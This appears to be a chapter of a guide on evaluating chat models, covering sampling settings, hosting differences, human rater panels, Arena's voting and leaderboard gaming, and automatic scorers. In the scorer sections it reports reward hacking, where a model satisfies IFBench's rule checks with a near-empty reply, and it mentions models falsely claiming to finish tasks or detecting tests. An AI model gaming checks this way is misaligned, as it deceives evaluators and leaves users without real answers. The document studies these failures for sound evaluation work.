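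It is usually better to run each model at the sampling settings its developer recommends than to use one temperature for all of them, because developers tune their models for different settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the company traced a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The near-zero temperature that Ji and colleagues chose for BELLE would break that rule. Collecting several answers per prompt helps with the added randomness of a higher temperature. For the mathematics competition AIME 2025, Moonshot averages 32 attempts at each question.

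Moonshot also publishes the answer-length limits it used to score Kimi K2.6, which range from 16,384 tokens for reading text in images to 98,304 for AIME. A limit of 4,000 tokens would be ample for a letter, but a reasoning model could use all of it on intermediate steps and never reach the answer. The score would then be low because of the limit, and a human rater who sees only a blank reply couldn't tell that the limit was the cause.

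Blank replies can also come from a failing server. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found hosts that returned an empty reply with a success code. Others put an error message in an apparently successful reply. If the evaluator sends these replies for grading, the model gets the lowest mark for the server's failure. Counting each model's empty and truncated answers before grading catches most such cases, and the evaluator can then rerun the failures.

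Reasoning also needs care in multi-turn conversations. Moonshot's service checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back with the next request, because Kimi's input should include it. A model with reasoning on is best treated as a separate entry from the same model with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues measured which of several equivalent tools each model chose, and the choices of a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B differed from those of four other Qwen3 models about 14 times as much as those four models' choices differed from one another. That version has its own weights, so the figure shows the effect of training for reasoning rather than of turning reasoning on in the same model.

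### Numerical precision and the choice of host

Large models need a lot of memory, so people often store the weights in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, which fill 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 400 at 8 bits and 200 at 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent set of notes on the model, points out that Meta distributes a 16-bit and an 8-bit version but measured its published benchmark scores at 16 bits.

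Quantising a model to 8 bits seems to change it little. When Wang and colleagues compared 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the originals, both copies passed all three identity tests. At 4 bits, both failed the two tests based on text, but only Llama failed the test based on tool choice. These tests detect differences and do not measure quality, and two small models are weak evidence for a general rule. Moonshot warns that short benchmarks can hide the damage from quantisation, so its checks include AIME, where models give very long answers. A set of short prompts could also miss this damage.

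Evaluators who can't afford the hardware have to rent access from a host, and hosts differ in all the settings above. Wang and colleagues report that an audit by Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints produced different output from the reference. *DiFR* (2025) compared hosted versions of Llama 3.1 8B with locally run copies. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit copy's, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit copy, the precision it advertises. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra was further from the 16-bit copy's.

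In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited seven routes to a DeepSeek model. They sent each route the same 12 short contexts many times and compared the distribution of the replies with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official service. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The official route scored about zero (−0.0007), and the six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57. If two words each had a 50% probability in the reference, a host would score 0.12 by returning one of them 74% of the time and 0.57 by returning it 97% of the time.

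It is less clear how much these gaps matter to a user. Wu and colleagues found little connection between them and accuracy on GPQA, the set of expert-written questions. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate through one host, DigitalOcean, was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that required the least model output and 13.6% on the quarter that required the most. But long tasks tend to be harder on any host, and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison route did not grow steadily with length. Timeouts may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers work at Tencent, which also sells cloud services, so they have a stake in the results too.

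Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests behaviour more directly, by counting how often a hosted copy of Kimi calls a tool and checking whether each call has the right form. In November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Wu and colleagues put the size of this test at 4,000 requests. Even if a coin toss determined whether each request led to a call, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 90, so the two services did behave differently. Checking only the form of the calls would have missed this difference, because every call from both services was correctly formed.

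The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also depends on the host. Meta lists Llama 4 Scout's window as 10 million tokens, but *The Llama 4 Herd* gives 3.5 million on Amazon Bedrock and 131,000 on Cloudflare at launch. A model may therefore fail a question about a long document because it never received the end of the document.

Evaluators are safest running the weights on their own machines and reproducing a few of the developer's published scores before starting the real test. If the scores don't match, the setup probably needs fixing. Evaluators who rent access to the model should choose a single hosting company in advance, because marketplaces can send successive requests to different companies.

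### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make a run repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

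Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and changes the order of its additions to suit the batch size, which depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

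Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds for 1,000 requests after some tuning, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

Most evaluators don't need identical text from every run. Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and small changes in wording should largely average out over hundreds of prompts. But evaluators need to know how much the score varies when the model stays the same. They can measure this by running the model twice and comparing the two runs as if they came from different models. If one run wins by 52% to 48%, a similar lead over a different model means little. Some of the variation comes from the judge, whose verdicts can also vary between runs. If evaluators store every answer,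 another team can repeat the grading even if it can't reproduce the text.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, the model people could download was not the one voters had judged on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a leading ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on LMArena, which put that version in second place. Meta disclosed that the version was experimental, but in a sentence that combined the low cost of the released model with the experimental version's score.

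Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. Maverick's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Adjusting for length and formatting moved the model from second place to fifth.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version of Maverick ranked second was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", promised stricter rules and added the released version to the ranking. By April 12, the released version ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the thirty-place gap may overstate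 the difference in quality. Still, a buyer who chose Maverick for its second place would have downloaded a model that voters liked noticeably less.

Meta did not deny using a separate version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described this one as optimised for chat, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because hosts had not yet got their setups right. Given how much hosts differ, this may well have been true of some services in the first week, but it doesn't explain why Meta entered a different model in the ranking. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged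 a little bit", according to The Decoder, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A change in scoring rules raised the Llama 4 results in the same week. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers that read "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, Scout's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, although the models had not changed.

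Arena, the voting site, has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires providers that show a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Providers may still choose the system prompt, so a ranked model can have the released weights but answer differently from a downloaded copy.

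### What to record

*Ambient LLMs* is a good example of a repeatable setup. It gives the exact revision of the evaluation software, the version numbers of four other programs, the chat template and the commands. For a chat evaluation, another team needs:

- the exact name and revision of the weights, and their numerical precision
- the chat template and the full system prompt, including any default that the template inserts
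- the temperature, top-p, answer-length limit and reasoning mode
- the software versions and hardware or, for a rented model, the host and the dates
- the number of answers per prompt, and what happened to empty, truncated and failed ones
- every prompt as the model received it, and every answer in full

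## Collecting human judgements, from small panels and from public voting

An evaluator can recruit a small panel to judge the models' answers to the prompts, controlling what the panelists see and which instructions they follow. A website can instead let anyone ask a question and vote on the replies, as Arena does. A panel's work is easier to check, but a public site collects far more votes, on requests the voters chose themselves.

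### Designing a panel

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people to compare six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. In a larger study that year for TencentLLMEval, Xie and colleagues had three people judge each of 5,140 pairs of answers from 11 models.

| | MT-Bench study | TencentLLMEval |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities | Trained staff, with domain experts in reserve |
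| Judgements | About 3,000 | About 15,000 |
| Raters per pair of answers | Just over one on average | Three |
| Possible verdicts | One answer is better, or a tie | One answer is better, both are good, or both are bad |
| Criteria | Six, in no order of priority | Seven, in order of priority |
| If a rater can't judge | May skip up to five questions | Skips the question, and an expert reviews it |

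Zheng and colleagues considered their raters experts because graduate students are more skilled than the average crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online. But a graduate student in history may know little about code, so raters could see a reference solution for some questions, such as those on mathematics. Experts are most useful when an answer can be wrong in ways that a layperson would miss. Ordinary users may be better judges of a letter to a landlord. A developer of a medical assistant probably needs doctors to check the facts and patients to say whether they understood the answer.

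The right number of raters per item depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. Extra raters help when individual verdicts matter, for instance when the evaluator will use them to check a judge model. For ranking models, it is usually better to use the extra judgements to cover more prompts. With 900 judgements from these raters and two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.7 percentage points for one rater on each of 900 prompts, and about 2.2 points for three raters on each of 300.

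Both teams hid the models' names. Raters may also favour an answer because of its position, a bias researchers had observed in human decisions long before chat models existed. Raters for MT-Bench had instructions to disregard the order and length of the answers, but people can't always do this. Randomising the order, as Tencent did, is safer, because any remaining preference for the left-hand answer then affects all models about equally. Evaluators should also look for answers in which a model names itself or its developer, since these defeat the blinding.

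A tie option saves raters from guessing, but the votes contain little information if raters choose it too often. Zheng and colleagues asked their raters to use it sparingly. Xie and colleagues split ties into "equally good" and "equally bad". Their win rate counts a win as 1, an equally good pair as 0.5, and an equally bad pair as 0. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, raters prefer model A on 40 and model B on 30, and rate the two equally good on 10 and equally bad on 20. A's win rate is then 45% and B's is 35%. The rates sum to only 80% because both models failed on the other 20% of prompts, which an ordinary tie option would not distinguish from prompts where both did well.

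Written guidelines tell raters what "better" means. The MT-Bench raters had to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail in a single verdict. If one rater cares most about accuracy and another about creativity, they can disagree even though both are following the instructions. Tencent's guidelines reduce this problem by ranking the criteria:

1. safety
2. neutrality
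3. factual correctness
4. following instructions
5. logical consistency
6. fluent language
7. informativeness

Under this order, a dull but correct answer beats a charming one with a false claim. The order doesn't suit every request. For example, someone who wants a one-sided speech for a debating contest would put following instructions above neutrality. Scoring each criterion separately would let the evaluator choose the priorities later, but it takes raters longer.

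Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether the winning answer was good. To measure this, Tencent's raters graded answers individually as 0 (fail), 1 (pass) or 2 (excellent). GPT-4 was the strongest model in the pairwise comparisons, but on average across six areas of use, only 35% of its answers earned a 2. In dialogue, only 19% did.

### Checking the raters

Some raters click through without reading. To find them, Xie and colleagues gave all raters the same set of 20 or more questions, most of which had objective answers. If at least 80% of raters gave the same verdict on a question, they treated that verdict as correct, and they flagged anyone who disagreed with these verdicts more than three times. They also calculated how strongly each rater favoured one model over the other, and flagged those more than 1.7 standard deviations from the average.

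Neither check is reliable alone. The first can penalise a rater for being right, because most disagreements on the shared questions concerned answers with a correct result but faulty reasoning, and an attentive rater is more likely to notice the flaw. Four or five of every 50 careful raters would fail the second by chance. Tencent therefore discarded a rater's work only if the rater failed both checks. If this affected more than 15% of the judgements, a panel of experts reviewed them.

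Raters work too fast to look up the claims in a long answer, and this is harder to fix. Tencent expected each person to make about 300 judgements a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours. Zheng and colleagues paid $20 for 20 questions and estimated that this came to about $35 an hour, which implies around 100 seconds per question. In that time, a rater had to read four answers, two to the opening question and two to the follow-up, and vote twice.

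Panels are also expensive, and developers may underestimate the cost. Xie and colleagues estimated 0.1 yuan per item, but by their own figures, judging 10,000 questions takes 50 people two days, each on a salary of 6,000 yuan a month. At 22 working days a month, that comes to about 27,000 yuan, or 2.7 yuan per question.

### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree partly because they get tired, misread the request or overlook a missing requirement. More raters, more time and reference answers all reduce disagreement from such mistakes.

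Raters also have different tastes. One reader likes a warm tone in a business email and another finds it unprofessional. Adding raters doesn't remove these differences, but it gives a better estimate of how many people hold each view. If 55% of readers prefer model A's style, a majority vote on every prompt could make A look like the clear winner, although nearly half the users would be happier with B. Evaluators should therefore keep the individual votes. In Tencent's panel, the agreement rate was 0.81 for reasoning but only 0.49 for multi-turn dialogue. The team attributed the lower rate to the many subjective questions in that area.

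Finally, a single careful rater may find more than one verdict defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace this to missing context and vague criteria, such as "toxic" without a definition. Suppose a user writes only "Explain inflation." One model gives a short explanation with an example about the price of bread, and the other covers interest rates and the money supply. The first answer is better for a child and the second for an economics student, but the rater doesn't know who is asking. A tie would be misleading, because the rater doesn't think the answers are equally good for either reader.

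If raters have to choose one verdict, the evaluator can't tell whether they disagree with each other or each find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and 50 say yes. Half may be convinced that it is and half that it isn't, or all 100 may think both answers are reasonable and have picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people rate, forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the instructions cover every case where more than one answer is reasonable, for example with a "maybe" option.

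Their preferred remedy is to let raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide how to treat the unclear items. A moderator might remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reading, while a chat model developer might add the missing context to the prompt and collect new votes. Allowing several verdicts makes the task more complicated for raters, so it may not be worthwhile for prompts with a clear purpose.

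### Confident answers and missed errors

Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong, because the same features of an answer sway all of them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) found that a single preference score reflected most of the qualities they considered important, but gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

They then used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. This is more serious than a preference for confident prose, because it also affects panels that score accuracy separately. Asking raters whether an answer is accurate only helps if they have the time and means to check.

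Hosking and Blunsom also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive, as one would expect if raters reward confidence. The models in their study are long out of date, but raters still have the same difficulty judging claims they can't check.

Llama 4 Maverick's drop in rank after Arena adjusted for them suggests that length and formatting sway people too. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information and headings can make it easier to read. But a panel that sees only polished, well-formatted answers will find it hard to say how much of its preference is for the content. An evaluator who mainly cares about content can remove the formatting before showing the answers to the panel.

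### When raters saw GPT-4's opposing verdict

The MT-Bench study tested how firmly raters held their views. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed GPT-4's verdict and explanation. The rater could then call the verdict wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Raters considered GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

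GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on roughly a third of comparisons when ties count as verdicts, so about one vote in nine would have changed. Some of those changes were probably corrections. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for four headlines about bioenergy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully, and according to GPT-4's explanation, one model's headlines don't address ethics at all. A rater who missed this would have good reason to change their vote.

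The test doesn't establish that GPT-4 was right in the other cases. Raters saw an argument only when they disagreed with GPT-4, so they could only change their votes towards its verdicts. A fluent argument for the opposite side might have changed as many votes among the raters who had agreed with GPT-4. A fairer test would show all the raters arguments for both answers.

In the remaining 41% of cases, raters thought GPT-4's verdict was reasonable but kept their own. One would expect this if many pairs of answers have more than one defensible verdict. It also means that counting every mismatch between a judge and a person as the judge's mistake will underestimate the judge.

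Human votes can still serve as the standard, but a quick first vote only roughly measures what a person would prefer after some thought. Evaluators can improve the measurement by giving raters more time or a chance to reconsider. They should record the original votes before any rater sees a model's opinion, or they risk checking a model judge against people whom a model has already persuaded.

### How public voting works on Arena

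A visitor to Arena sends a request to two anonymous models and can continue the conversation with both. The visitor then votes for one or declares a tie, and learns the models' names only after voting. Arena doesn't pay its voters. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the total at more than 10 million by June 2026.

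Public voting has several advantages over a panel. Voters write the requests themselves, so they know what they wanted, whereas a panel member has to guess what a stranger needed. New prompts arrive every day, which makes the test harder to memorise than a fixed set. There are also enough votes to rank models separately for different languages and kinds of task.

In return, Arena gives up most of a panel's controls. Voters bring their own questions, so Arena can't identify careless voters by giving everyone the same ones. Usually only one person judges each pair of answers, so the votes alone can't show how often two people would agree. Voters also don't need expertise in the subject they ask about. Someone who asks how a medicine works often does so because they don't know, and they may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently.

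The voters also differ from the general public. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers and say they tend to like puzzles and mathematics problems. One published sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words, which ruled out questions about long documents.

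The mix of requests changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that handles Russian well would have gained from this shift without improving.

The prompts are also not all new. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. About 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer who receives many of one month's prompts can therefore prepare for part of the next month's test.

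### Private variants and unequal access to data

Singh and colleagues used records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models, to examine how Arena treated different developers. They found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under false names, and publish only the result they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories.

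Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good, because chance affects every score and probably raised the highest one. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

The team tested this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is not surprising. But a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would have moved up several places without any improvement in the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

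Some of that larger gap may be real. A developer that tests two versions and releases the one people prefer gives its users a better model, which deserves a higher rank. But it doesn't deserve the points it gains from extra luck, or the advantage over competitors who didn't know they could do the same. The size of the effect across the whole ranking is hard to determine. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. More versions should produce a larger gain, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

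Developers also received very different amounts of data from the site:

| Developer or group | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| – OpenAI alone | 20.4% |
| – Google alone | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The gap per model is smaller than these totals suggest. If the other 119 models in the study were proprietary, each received on average about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model. The gap between developers is larger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

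Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. New models need many votes quickly, which may explain some of the peaks. But Arena had committed in December 2024 to showing models at a consistent rate, and these figures are from the following three months.

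A developer that hosts its own model for Arena sees every prompt the site sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models, the developer may have to ask Arena for the data and can get only 20% of it.

Access to Arena data is valuable. In one experiment, training on it more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, while the model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. The training made the model better at the kind of request that Arena's visitors send, without improving its knowledge.

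Arena also all but stopped showing 205 models, by Singh and colleagues' count, although its public list of retired models named only 47. The rate of removal was somewhat higher for open-weight models (87.8%) than for proprietary ones (80%). Removing a model can distort the ranking of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, voters' requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When one model dropped out halfway through, the order of the four changed because its results from the earlier task mix still counted. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often they did so on Arena.

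The team recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena later required that a public version match the one it tested, but a developer can still gain an advantage by testing many versions and releasing the one with the luckiest score. Counting only votes cast after release would remove that luck from the score.

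### Careless votes, rigged votes and narrow leads

Voters who click at random pull every model's win rate towards 50%, but with enough votes they don't change the ranking. If a model would win 60% of its comparisons with careful voters, and 10% of voters click at random, its win rate falls only to 59%.

Deliberate votes for one model are a greater threat. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 comparisons and its supporters add 150 more wins. Its win rate rises from 50% to 52.4%, enough to overtake close competitors. Hiding the models' names makes such voting harder, but supporters may recognise a model by its style or ask which company made it. Researchers reported in early 2025 that a few hundred rigged votes could skew Arena's ranking.

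When two models are close, a handful of votes can decide their order, even if every vote is honest. If one model has won 1,005 of 2,000 comparisons against another, removing 11 of those wins, about half a percent of all the votes, puts the other model ahead. Collecting more votes helps only if the models really differ, and a lead this small hardly matters to a buyer. An evaluator can look for fragile rankings by removing a few votes at a time and checking whether the order changes.

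### Arena as a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling model developers and other companies AI Evaluations, a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026, according to Constantin, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly twice its January valuation.

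Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch highlighted in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena presents itself as neutral. In its October announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it argued that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

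Arena has a strong commercial reason to protect that reputation, because a ranking that people believed was for sale would soon be worthless to its customers. But a developer can still benefit from paying without buying a better rank, because detailed feedback on what Arena's voters like helps it tune its next model to their taste, much as extra data did in 2025. A small open-weight team may not be able to afford that feedback.

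Arena is also starting to evaluate models on more than which answer people prefer. The October announcement introduced a ranking for alignment, which covers whether a model takes actions the user didn't request, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. A voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss these failures. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

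## Setting up an automatic scorer

An automatic scorer can use a program to check every requirement that has an exact definition, such as a word limit, and a judge model to assess the rest.

### What rules can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built around 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check. These include a minimum word count, a list of forbidden words, a fixed number of bullet points, a ban on commas and a required closing phrase.

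Even these checks can be wrong. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match, and the program reports a failure that no reader would notice. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate a strict score, which uses the answer as it stands, and a loose score, which also accepts an answer that passes once the program has removed the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose score can wrongly accept an answer, since one that exceeds its word limit may pass once its opening line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

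Scoring each instruction instead of each prompt raised GPT-4's strict score to 83.6%. An answer that follows two of a prompt's three instructions fails when scored by prompt but earns two passes out of three when scored by instruction, so evaluators need to state which score they are reporting.

By 2025, models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark that replaces IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction with 58 new ones, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's instructions. That is plausible, but they also chose the new instructions to be challenging, so some of the drop reflects the difficulty of those instructions.

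*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out that most rule-checked benchmarks are in English. CFBench, which covers real-world requests in Chinese, relies mainly on a judge with checklists. Developers can't simply reuse the English programs for Chinese, because it is written without spaces between words, so even a word count needs a new rule.

### What rules miss

A program that counts words can't check whether they answer the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate answers to IFBench prompts from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts this reply as a complete success, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

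Among the frontier models tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. Some of the loss in quality may be unavoidable. Anyone would find it hard to write a good tiramisu recipe without using any word twice, an example given by Pyatkin and colleagues. But DeepSeek could easily have included five numbers and still given its explanation. The problem affects buyers too because, according to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's checks alone.

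Training a model to pass the checks makes this worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, this way. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Using rules and a judge together is better than using either alone. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes VIFBench, in which every writing task has at least one constraint that a program can check and one that depends on meaning. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks with an open-weight judge, QwQ-32B, and averages their results to reward a model during training. A plain average is risky for evaluation because an empty answer that obeys every rule could still get half marks. Reporting the scores separately avoids this. If a user wants a letter to a landlord in under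 100 words, the program can count the words and the judge can decide whether the letter is clear and polite.

### Comparing two answers or grading one

An evaluator setting up a judge first has to choose between pairwise comparison and single-answer grading. With ten models and 1,000 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders takes 90,000 calls to the judge, while single-answer grading takes 10,000.

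Kim and colleagues chose single-answer grading for the BiGGen Bench so that they could add a model later without comparing it with all the others. However, a judge may give two answers the same grade even when one is slightly better. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge MT-Bench answers both by grading them individually and by comparing them in pairs. The verdicts matched in 70% of cases when ties counted, and in 95% to 97% of cases where neither format produced a tie, so most disagreements were over whether one answer was better at all.

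*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can score one answer higher when grading each separately, then prefer the other in a direct comparison. Pairwise comparison is usually better for a few similar models, such as two versions of the same model. Single-answer grading suits a long, growing list of models.

### Overall verdict or checklist

A judge can give one overall verdict or answer a checklist of yes/no questions about a response. The checklist score is the share of items the response meets. Developers can see which requirements the model missed, but every item counts equally unless they set weights.

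Yes/no questions are fairly easy to judge consistently. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 such items, and a single judge model agreed with a reviewer on an average of 89.9%. The items concerned software specifications, which are more clear-cut than the tone of a letter.

The questions a judge model uses to assess answers should fit the particular request. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) tested 15 judging procedures with 25 open-weight models on 1,030 pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. A simple prompt that asked only for a verdict matched the human choice 66.2% of the time, averaged over the models and four datasets. Agreement was 67.1% when the judge first wrote up to three questions about the request, but 63.6% when it assessed general qualities such as accuracy and fluency, each in a separate step.

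That average combines opposite effects on different datasets. Listing general qualities raised agreement on MT-Bench from 70.7% to 72.5%, but on a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, agreement fell from 53.5% to 42.3%, which is worse than guessing. A polished answer to the wrong question can have most of these qualities, so listing them may distract the judge from the request.

### The rating scale

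A judge that grades single answers needs a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one set is consistently higher.

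| Scale | All 150 items | The 25 MT-Bench items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale matched human judgments best overall, but 0 to 10 did best on the MT-Bench items, which are the closest to ordinary chat. There were only 25 of those items, so that reversal could easily be chance. The low agreement on MT-Bench is less likely to be chance, because all three scales did much worse there than on the full set, which includes tasks with clearer answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are.

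The study compares scales with different ranges, but both people and models could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the shortest scale, so it doesn't show how many separate grades a judge can use well. Other evidence suggests that the number is small. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 graded answers out of ten for ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, its scores separated only three levels of quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). The difference between a 7 and an 8 for a single answer may therefore not reflect a difference in quality.

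A scale from 0 to 5 with a written description of each grade is a sensible default. Evaluators shouldn't change the scale midway, because converting old scores isn't reliable. Li and colleagues had each judge model score MT-Bench responses on three scales, then converted the scores to a common range. Agreement between a judge's scores on the different scales was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.48 for a small Mistral model.

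### Reasoning before the verdict

Judge prompts usually put the explanation before the verdict, because an explanation written afterward can't influence the verdict and may only justify a hasty choice.

Asking a judge model to explain before it gives a verdict has a small measured benefit. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five judge prompts and found that putting the verdict first was slightly worse on average, especially for small models. But in the study by Liu and colleagues, asking for the explanation first lowered average agreement with people from 66.2% to 65.6%. Explanations are still useful because a developer can read them to find out why a verdict went wrong. The order of the visible text probably matters less for a model with its reasoning mode on, because it works through the problem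 before it answers.

### Reference answers for mathematics

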